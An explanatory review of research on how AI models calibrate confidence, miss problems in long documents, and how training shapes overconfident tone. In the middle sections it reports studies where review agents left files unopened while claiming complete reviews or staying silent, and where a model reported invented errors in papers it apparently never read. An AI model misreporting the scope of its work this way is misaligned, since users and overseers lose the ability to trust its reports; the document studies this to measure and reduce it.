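Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that longer reasoning made models' confidence less well calibrated. They had models guess the confidence labels removed from 300 statements in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many of their findings with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence. As Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a larger reasoning budget, its guesses became more confident, but beyond a modest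 budget their accuracy levelled off or fell.

But the models were guessing how sure the scientists were, and a model could do that poorly yet still judge its own answers well. The best model without web search got 48.7% of the labels right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with search got 89.3%. Some of that gain may have come from looking up the answers, since the IPCC publishes the labelled reports.

Reasoning generally improved calibration when researchers asked models about their own answers. *ConfidenceBench* found that more reasoning effort usually improved it. In Michael's study, the correlation between stated confidence and the real probability on LifeEval was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others, though the reasoning models were also generally newer or larger.

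Amit and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between models of the same design and size, with and without training to reason. This training made the answers more accurate and lowered the ECE, but it also made confidence worse at ranking the right parts above the wrong ones. The lower ECE seems to have come entirely from the higher accuracy, because even a model that states high confidence in everything can have a lower ECE when it is right more often.

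So longer reasoning may well make a review more accurate and its average confidence more realistic, while making the confidence figures for individual comments less useful for deciding which ones to check. This is an inference from SALT's artificial tasks and would need testing on real reviews.

### What the reviewer didn't raise

Conferences ask reviewers to rate their confidence, and AI reviewers usually rate theirs higher than people do. In *PRAIB* (2026), every combination of model and prompt gave higher confidence ratings on average than people did, and one Qwen model exceeded the typical human rating by more than a point. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found a gap of about 0.3 to 0.8 points for most models. Some models gave higher confidence ratings than people even though their scores for the papers were the same or lower.

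Neither comparison shows that the models were overconfident, meaning wrong more often than their ratings implied, because neither compared the ratings with accuracy. Human reviewers also use these ratings to indicate how well they know the field, and a model may have been trained on more of its literature than they have read.

Even a perfect confidence rating for each comment would not account for problems that no comment mentions. This is a minor issue in SALT because its tasks determine how long a correct answer should be, and precision and coverage rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.98. A review has no required length, so a model can raise its precision by making only the comments it rates with high confidence.

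*Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) tested models on financial texts in English, French and Greek. Eight leading models answered 97% to 99% of its recognition questions correctly. But when they had to select every relevant fact for the groups they had recognised, they missed at least one fact in 27% to 42% of the groups. Depending on the model and language, 88.5% to 100% of the facts they selected were right, but they found only 51.6% to 83.5% of the facts they should have selected.

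Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) came close to testing whether reviewers can estimate their own coverage in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They had 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. The agents did not have to give a percentage, but the researchers could check their reports against a full record of what each agent had opened.

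The five tasks, which included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, each had one to four planted defects. All the files in a task fit within the amount of text each model could handle at once. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the reviews. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, they either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap.

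| What the agent did | Reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 152 | 76.8% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to find. An admission is still worth taking seriously, but the lack of one is much less informative. The reviews in the first three rows together missed 45% of the planted defects, and none warned the reader that files had gone unread.

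More capable models were not more likely to disclose gaps in their work. In a separate experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the work to other agents. This led the models to open more files, but the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose the gap 83% to 100% of the time.

These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use. The researchers chose large, scattered collections of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also used a language model to judge what each report claimed, but the finding that most reviews were incomplete doesn't depend on its judgements, because the record showed which files each agent had opened.

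An agent can truthfully say that it opened every file without having read every line or found every defect. The agents that opened every file missed about a third of the defects, and in 17.8% of those reviews they had read less than half of the lines. An agent reported a defect 83.2% of the time when it had seen every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when it had not.

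## Why do models miss problems in long documents?

A model can miss a problem in a long document because it never reads the passage that contains the problem, or makes little use of that passage. It may also read two conflicting passages without comparing them. Sometimes the problem is an omission, so no passage contains it. Or the model may record the problem while it works and then leave it out of the review. Recent tests suggest that length alone reduces the stronger models' performance fairly little when a question concerns one part of the text, but more when the answer depends on many parts, as much of reviewing does.

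### Passages the model skips or barely uses

Smyth and colleagues found that agents reviewing sets of files often leave some of them unopened. These agents hardly ever report a defect in lines they haven't seen.

Something similar may explain a result in *When Auditors Fabricate*, by Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026). They planted three errors in each of a set of published papers: a typo, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase, such as "dolphin choir" for "supply chain". Gemini 3.0 Pro found 3 of 6 errors when it checked one paper at a time and 18 of 30 in small batches, but only 4 of 144 in large batches. For the large batches, it also listed errors that were in none of the papers, including a "telepathic squirrel", and gave page numbers for them.

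This collapse is unlikely to be an effect of batch size, although Parekh and colleagues present it as one. The large batches had eight papers each, and the model had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven. The model had to fetch every paper from a web address, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have failed to do so, in which case it wrote detailed reports on papers it had not read.

Even when a model receives the whole text, it may use some parts more than others. The best-known study of this, *Lost in the Middle* (2023), gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. As *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) recounts, accuracy was higher when the document was near the beginning or end of the set, and lowest when it was in the middle.

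*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that this dip comes from the structure of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and measures it in a small model at the very start of training. Later training can still remove it. A method in *Make Position Uninformative* (2026) eliminated the dip in Vicuna-7B, a small older model, and raised accuracy in the middle by up to 18 percentage points.

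Some newer models still have the dip. In *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 made least use of evidence near the middle of inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. (Tokens are the text fragments a model processes, each about three-quarters of an English word. A typical machine-learning conference paper has around 20,000.)

The size of the dip depends heavily on the surrounding text. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem at the end or in the middle of a long input and filled the rest with other maths problems. These other problems had worked solutions in one version and none in the other. The table shows the percentage of 50 target problems that each of four newer models solved, with the result for the end position listed first and the middle second.

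| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 → 96 | 98 → 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 → 96 | 100 → 68 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 → 98 | 100 → 64 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 → 68 | 100 → 44 |

On solved problems, three of the four models did about as well in the middle of the input as at the end. The fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 32 points lower in the middle, an improvement over an earlier model from the same company, which lost 88. On unsolved problems, all four models lost at least 20 points, even though the input was only an eighth as long.

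In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. The models had apparently often solved the wrong problem, so these losses don't necessarily mean that they overlooked the target problem. A reviewer doesn't have to pick one question from many similar ones, so a position in the middle probably matters less in a review than the right-hand column suggests.

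### Does length itself cause mistakes?

Questions about longer documents are often harder, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show that length is to blame. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept the problems the same and inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question. They also had the models recite the information word for word, to check that the models could still find it. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

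In tests of models that are now old, accuracy could fall even when the added text was only blank spaces, but the effect was less consistent in larger models. With 30,000 tokens of blanks, GPT-4o lost 7 points on maths problems, 1 on multiple-choice questions and none on adding up variables, while a Gemini model gained 6 points on the maths problems.

Extra text may reduce accuracy by shortening the model's reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred irrelevant tokens could shorten Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18%, and longer additions cut it by half. On olympiad maths problems, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard ones. If the same happens when a model reviews documents, it would reason least about a flaw in the documents where finding it takes the most work.

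The most useful recent test on real documents comes from *Beyond Context Length*, by Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026). They collected 6,550 questions about texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and identified the passages that supported each answer. They then measured how widely those passages were spread:

Dispersion = irrelevant text between the first and last needed passages / all irrelevant text

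Suppose 1,000 of a document's 100,000 tokens are needed, and they lie within a stretch of 50,000. That stretch contains 49,000 of the document's 99,000 irrelevant tokens, so the dispersion is 49,000/99,000, or about 0.49. If all the needed text is in one block, the dispersion is zero.

The four models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Qin and colleagues compared a fairly short document with a fairly long one from the same task (the 25th and 75th percentiles of length). The predicted score for the longer document was 1.13 points lower when the needed passages were close together and 2.01 points lower when they were spread out. Even the two-point loss is small, and the two figures differ by less than one point, although the researchers call the decline for spread-out passages sharp. Scores were about 6.5 points higher on questions that needed little information from a small area than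 on questions that needed a lot from a wide one. These are associations in existing questions, so something else about the questions may explain part of them.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The leading models did well on several of the basic tasks, but every model's scores fell steeply as the tasks got harder.

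All of these tests give the model a question to answer, but a reviewer also has to work out what to ask. None of the tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

*ProReviewer* compares reviews of shorter and longer papers. Its system reads a paper one section at a time. Judge models rated the system's reviews of papers with more than 26,000 tokens only 1% lower than its reviews of papers with fewer than 14,000. For most of the other systems, ratings fell by 5% to 8%. The judges rated qualities such as technical depth and references to specific passages, so coverage could have fallen further without affecting the ratings.

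### Conflicts between distant passages

Many problems involve two passages that each look fine alone. For example, a report's methods section might list 120 participants, while the groups in a table 40 pages later add up to 112. To be sure of finding every such conflict, a reviewer would have to compare each passage with every other one, which is n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n passages. A document with 20 passages has 190 pairs, and one five times as long has 4,950, about 26 times as many.

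A model can draw on all the earlier text as it processes a passage, so it doesn't have to write out each comparison. But it isn't guaranteed to compare any particular pair of passages, and its review doesn't list the pairs it checked.

Splitting the document shortens each input but prevents the model from directly comparing passages in different batches. If someone submits the 100 passages in five separate batches of 20, each batch has 190 pairs, or 950 in total. The model never sees the passages in the other 4,000 pairs together. OpenAIReview, which works passage by passage, partly compensates with a running summary, but the summary may omit a detail that conflicts with a later passage.

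The main planted-error studies used short papers or only the first pages of longer ones, so they provide little evidence about conflicts between distant passages. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) includes a book-length test, with 120 contradictions planted in stories and the two halves of a contradiction up to about 101,000 words apart. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported all 120. The same model made the least use of the middle of much shorter inputs in *General Decision Models*, so the result evidently depends on the task as well as the length.

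The search in the story test was much easier than in an ordinary review, because the model was told to report only conflicts whose later passage was in certain chapters at the end. In a document of 100 passages, checking only for conflicts that involve the last five would leave 485 pairs to compare instead of 4,950. Still, the result is good evidence that distance alone need not stop a current model from finding a conflict when it is told where to look.

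*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) tested two simple methods for finding inconsistencies in a model specification, a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. Both gave a model access to a full specification and asked for inconsistencies without such guidance. The methods reported 9 and 16 inconsistencies, and all 25 were wrong. The model often found two passages that seemed to conflict and missed a nearby exception that resolved the conflict.

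Checking pairs of passages isn't always enough, because an exception like this adds a third passage to compare. A document of 100 passages has 161,700 possible groups of three.

Breaking the specification into linked rules helped somewhat. When asked to find inconsistencies among these rules, a model reported 221, of which 3 were real. Verifying each candidate in a separate step lowered the cost per real inconsistency found from $15.82 to $11.12. None of these results measures what share of the real inconsistencies the model found.

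Another approach, used by the checker in *Lost in Stories* (2026), is to scan a story for passages that are likely to contradict something, such as statements about the timeline or a character, and then compare only those passages in pairs. This keeps the number of comparisons manageable, but the checker can't detect a conflict if the scan misses either passage.

### Missing text

An omission is harder to find than a wrong statement because there is no passage to examine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested an easy version of finding omissions. Models received an original text and a copy with about 10% of the lines or numbers removed, and had to identify what was missing. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to code.

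They scored each model with the F1 measure, which combines precision and coverage:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

If 14 lines are missing and a model lists ten lines, seven of them correctly, its precision is 70%, its coverage is 50% and its F1 score is 58%. Listing every line in the document would give full coverage but very low precision, so the F1 score would also be low.

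The best average scores for finding deleted lines were 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 69.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although a simple program could do the task perfectly. No model scored above 40% on changes to code. Length can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. Models were much better at finding inserted lines. When the insertions came from Harry Potter, the three models tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

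Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on other parts of its input. At each step, the model computes how relevant each earlier token is and takes more information from the most relevant ones. A deleted line has no tokens for the model to attend to.

To test this explanation, the researchers put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick and from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. These gains fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. Even with the marker, Claude scored only 64.9% on changes to code, so trouble attending to gaps can't be the only cause.

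Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is discouraging for reviews, because a real paper may lack only one important statement.

*AbsenceBench* tested models from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may be much better at comparing two texts. But a model reviewing a paper has no complete original to compare it with. It has to know that a paper of this kind should include, for instance, the number of participants excluded, and notice that the number is missing. Newer models still struggled with this in Litvak's 2026 test, where all seven errors that no system caught were deletions.

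Longer inputs seem to make it harder for models to recognise that something isn't there. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models with both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of text, and included questions about people or things that the documents never mention. All 26 models were less accurate overall with the longer input, and most invented answers to these questions more often. For GLM 4.5 Air, the rate of invented answers rose from 3.4% to 12.4%. These questions at least name the absent item, which a general request for a review does not.

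### Problems the model records but doesn't report

The system in *ProReviewer* keeps a log of the paper's claims, open questions and notes as it reads. The log can show whether the system overlooked a problem or found it and dropped it. When the system reads new evidence, it can mark a claim as supported, weak or invalid. Each strength or weakness in the final review has to cite entries in the log.

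The researchers examined 150 cases in which the final review had missed a planted error, 50 for each of three kinds:

- **Altered results.** In about half of the cases, the system had not checked the altered number against the table or figure it came from. It might, for example, record a claimed improvement as supported when the table no longer showed one.
- **Altered conclusions.** In 44% of the cases, the log recorded the inconsistency but the review left it out. In one case the log marked a claim as weak because the conclusion overstated the results, but the review complained only about missing baselines and limited ablations (tests that remove parts of a method).
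- **Altered findings.** In 12 of the 50 cases, the error reversed cause and effect, so that "A causes B" became "B causes A". The system mentioned only three of these, and only vaguely. Both versions can sound plausible, so a reviewer has to work out from the experiment which one it supports.

The final reviews reported 27% of the altered conclusions. If the log contained 44% of the ones they missed, the system had recorded about 59% of all the altered conclusions, more than twice as many as it reported. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 cases. It also comes from a small 8-billion-parameter model, and stronger systems may be better at choosing what to report. But the AAAI-26 system, which ran on GPT-5, also dropped errors from one stage to the next.

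Printing the whole log would recover these errors but also report some that aren't real. Two human reviewers checked 172 of the entries that final reviews cited, and 12.8% misrepresented the paper. Many of these mistakes came from reading a number from the wrong row or column of a table.

Models may fail to report some problems because they treat them as less important. For *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in copies of 257 conference papers. They used a model to map how each paper's claims, evidence and methods depend on one another, then counted the links between each error and the nearest main claim. Review systems reported a smaller share of the errors that were more links from a main claim, though these weren't necessarily further from it in the text. The systems may have found minor errors and left them out, or they may have examined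 the details less carefully.

A model can also distort a source when writing about it. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources, five questions about a collection of 300 documents on attempts to ban TikTok in the United States. They gave the tools 10, 100 or all 300 documents, except that ChatGPT's limit was 100. One of the researchers checked the 40 responses sentence by sentence and found unsupported statements in 12. These made up 40% of the responses from ChatGPT, 40% of those from Gemini and 13% of those from NotebookLM.

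Most of these statements were unsupported interpretation, although a few responses contained made-up quotations. For example, the tools described a document's intended audience without evidence in the text, or presented a senator's opinion as fact. Hagar and colleagues don't report error rates by number of documents, so the study can't show whether adding documents made the answers worse. On the most specific question, ChatGPT and Gemini made unsupported statements regardless of how many documents they had.

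None of the questions asked for a review, but the same habit could cause a model to miss a problem when it writes one. If the model turns "the authors argue that the treatment works" into "the treatment works", it may then fail to check the claim. The reviewers who audited *ProReviewer*'s logs found a related mistake. One entry attributed to a paper an explanation for its modest savings in computation, but the cited passage gave no such explanation. The final review relied on that entry.

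## Why does the tone stay confident, and can training change it?

A model's tone stays confident largely because the later stages of training reward definite answers and rarely reward admitting doubt, so its mistakes tend to sound like everything else it writes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Researchers have shown that training with a different reward can make a model's stated confidence match its accuracy much more closely, both for short answers and for single sentences in long ones. The training studies below did not try this on a reviewer's estimate of how much it has missed.

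### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model is first trained to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. Its penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a type of sentence continues with "increased" 70% of the time and "decreased" 30% of the time. A model that gives those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61. One that gives "increased" 99% and "decreased" 1% averages 1.39, because its penalty is large whenever "decreased" comes next.

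This first stage, called pretraining, therefore favours calibrated probabilities. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two charts of GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions. The probabilities GPT-4 gave its answers matched its accuracy closely after pretraining, but less closely after later training.

A calibrated model still makes mistakes. No pattern links a person's name to a birthday, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about a fifth of all the birthdays wrong.

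The next stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning. Developers give the model example requests with good responses, and it learns to predict the responses in the same way as before. After that, they usually optimise the model against a reward. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer matches the key, or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer.

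### Models trust an answer more when it appears as their own

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this later training. They call the later versions "instruction-tuned", a term that here covers all training after pretraining. On multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, the later training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the chat format people normally use raised the ECE further, to 0.22.

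Those figures come from the probabilities of the answer letters. When the researchers asked for a percentage instead, even the pretrained models were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.39. For the fully trained models in chat format it was 0.61.

The researchers then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who gives it. They showed each model a question with an answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as the user's, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The table shows how much more confident the models were, in percentage points, when the answer was presented as their own.

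| How the model expressed its confidence | Six open-weight models, average | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of calling the answer true | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| A phrase, from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

The gap varied widely between models, from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model when it gave percentages to 46 points for the larger Qwen model when it chose phrases. It also appeared on arithmetic problems, common misconceptions and questions without answer options. Models often tend to agree with users, but that tendency would have produced the opposite result.

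The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so at least three-quarters of these answers were wrong, and the model might never have given many of them. The test therefore measures the effect of where an answer appears in the conversation. The question about percentages also referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may account for part of the gap.

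Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.10 to 0.26, depending on how the model gave its confidence, but the model remained overconfident. Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The totals averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's.

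An author could use this by pasting a review comment into a new conversation and asking how likely the comment is to be right. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested only questions with objective answers, so nobody can yet say how much this would help with review comments.

### If wrong answers cost nothing, guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of language models encourage guessing, as many school exams do. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

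They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still earns zero. The average score for answering is then:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) is greater than (1 − p)t. Multiplying out gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. So answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

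With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer, because it gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points (the paper's figure of two is a slip), and the same model would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether a code patch works. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented facts.

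The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less clear how much of the models' behaviour it explains, because developers don't have to train a model with the scoring rule later used to test it. The argument also explains guessing better than it explains tone. A grader that checks only the date would presumably give "probably 7 March" the same mark as "7 March", so including the hedge wouldn't lower the model's score. To explain why models leave hedges out, we have to look at graders that react to the wording.

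The reasoning of Kalai and colleagues seems to extend to reviews, though they don't discuss them. Suppose a grader gives one point for each valid comment and never looks for missed problems. Adding "I have probably found about half of the problems" to a review earns no points, and it might lower the score if the grader takes it as a sign of unfinished work.

A penalty for wrong comments would solve only part of this. With a threshold of 75%, the reviewer would do best to drop any comment with a 60% chance of being right. The review's precision would rise and its coverage would fall, but there would still be no penalty for missed problems. The reviewer would gain by admitting its limits only if the grader had information about what the review missed.

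### Do raters and reward models prefer assured wording?

*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the people who compare answers for training mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to produce text that looks like knowledge. This is plausible, but the essay supports it with reasoning rather than measurements of raters.

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people's average rating of a correct statement's correctness fell from 82 to 59 out of 100 when a hedge was added by mistake. These people were not rating answers for training, but if the raters who do so react the same way, they will often prefer a correct answer without a hedge to the same answer with one.

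Reward models are easier to test directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. A good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and finally a plain wrong answer. All five ranked the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong one. Their accuracy at choosing right answers also fell by 22.6% on average when those answers were hedged.

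In another test, Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence to answers and recorded which label each of the five reward models scored highest. An ideal reward model would give "high" the top score only when the answer was right. The correlation between the top-scoring label and correctness was 0.35 for the best model and about zero for the worst.

The reward models tested did not consistently score longer answers higher. The oldest one did, but several newer ones penalised length, sometimes so strongly that a concise wrong answer outscored a long correct one. Developers had trained the newer models to avoid the old bias and seem to have overcorrected.

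Reward models' bias against hedging can be reduced without retraining. In each of five reward models, Fein and colleagues found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates hedged from plain answers, and removed it. All five then penalized hedged answers less, and their average accuracy on a standard test stayed at 70.1%.

The study doesn't show how much these preferences affect finished models, because Fein and colleagues did not train any language models with the reward models they tested. Companies' private reward models may also behave differently.

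### Which training methods produce overconfidence?

Rewards can also distort a model's internal probabilities, even if the reward model has no bias about wording. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%. In pretraining, the model does best by giving A a probability of 60%. If the model instead gets a point for each right answer, choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while always choosing A earns 0.60. The reward pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

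Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, call this effect "sharpening". They argue that it also occurs in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. DPO keeps rewarding the model for widening the gap between the probabilities it gives the two answers, even after those probabilities stop being realistic.

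To test this, they further trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in three ways on the same data. The table shows averages over seven tasks. AUROC again measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
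| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable. Both methods lowered the ECE slightly, which they attribute to higher accuracy, and only DPO made the ranking worse. The model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment didn't test how such training affects a model that hasn't had it. The results do show that supervised fine-tuning can repair much of the miscalibration, at least on tasks the training covers.

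*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast. Supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE to about 0.07 on one task and 0.04 on another. GRPO made the models about 3% more accurate but left them extremely overconfident.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It followed small Mistral and Llama models from pretraining through each later training stage. DPO and reinforcement learning with automatic checks greatly increased the number of confident errors, by up to 13.7 times.

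These results help explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues blame instruction tuning while Xie and colleagues find that fine-tuning helps. At least some of the "instruction-tuned" models in the first study had also been optimised against rewards, and that stage probably caused much of the damage. Instruction tuning could still be partly to blame, because fine-tuning on sample conversations may have different effects from fine-tuning on questions with known answers.

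### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that a model gains by stating its confidence honestly. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it receives:

Reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, which here acts as a penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is:

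p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The model's choice of q doesn't affect the last part. The first part is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the honest figure gives the lowest average penalty. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60%, 0.33 for stating 90% and 0.40 for stating 100%. A scoring rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

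The reward also has to include c. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With both terms, a calibrated model's average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest when it chooses the answer most likely to be right.

Some other proper scoring rules would favor a deliberately wrong answer over the model's best one. If the penalty were logarithmic, a model whose best answer had a 30% chance of being right would score about −0.31 on average by giving that answer with 30% confidence, but zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

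The Brier reward can be derived from the exam that Kalai and colleagues propose by averaging over confidence thresholds. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging an exam of this kind over many thresholds produces a proper scoring rule. Multiplying all the marks by 1 − t, where t is the threshold, means that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t, then averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling the result gives the rewards that Damani and colleagues use, in which a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one loses q².

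They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs. With an ordinary reward for right answers, the model's ECE was 0.37. Adding the Brier term reduced the ECE to 0.03 and barely changed accuracy (62.1% instead of 63.0%). Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34.

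On six other sets of questions, the model had an ECE of 0.40 before this training. Training with the ordinary reward raised it to 0.46, and training with the Brier reward lowered it to 0.21. The improvement from the Brier reward partly carried over to unfamiliar questions, but the remaining error is still large. The model also sometimes stated high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

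### Confidence for each sentence of a long answer

A single confidence figure is of little use for judging a long answer. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence. The models described people, films, companies and other subjects, and GPT-4o checked each sentence against Wikipedia or search results. The training rewarded scores that matched the results of such fact-checks.

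The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B, which was trained only on part of the first dataset. The first figure is a version of the ECE that allows for partly correct sentences, and the second is the correlation between a sentence's score and its accuracy.

| Method | WildHallu | Bios | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model without this training | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.05 |
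| Comparing several answers to the same question | 0.22 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.64 | 0.23 / 0.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.15 / 0.59 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.28 / 0.53 |
| GRPO | 0.08 / 0.63 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 0.05 / 0.63 |
| DPO | 0.05 / 0.62 | 0.06 / 0.67 | 0.04 / 0.63 |

Before this training, the model had a low ECE on WildHallu, but its scores hardly distinguished accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. After training with GRPO or DPO, its scores did well on both measures, including on the two datasets not used in training. This method was about 20 times faster than comparing several answers.

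GRPO and DPO did little for calibration in Xie's experiment, but they did better than supervised fine-tuning in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The difference is probably in what the training rewarded. Zhang and colleagues' version of GRPO rewarded the model for matching its scores to the facts. Their DPO pairs contained the same text twice, once with accurate scores and once with random wrong ones. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't have to make a model overconfident.

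Even so, this training doesn't make the sentences themselves sound less certain. Zhang and colleagues chose not to penalise false statements as long as the model gave them low scores. A model could therefore write "She won the prize in 1987" and follow it with a score of 2. A reader who saw the text without the scores would find the tone as confident as before.

Like confidence ratings for review comments, these scores don't cover anything the model left out. Zhang and colleagues checked that their training did not make the answers shorter or less accurate, but they did not check whether the answers left out important facts. They tested only two fairly small models and no reviews.

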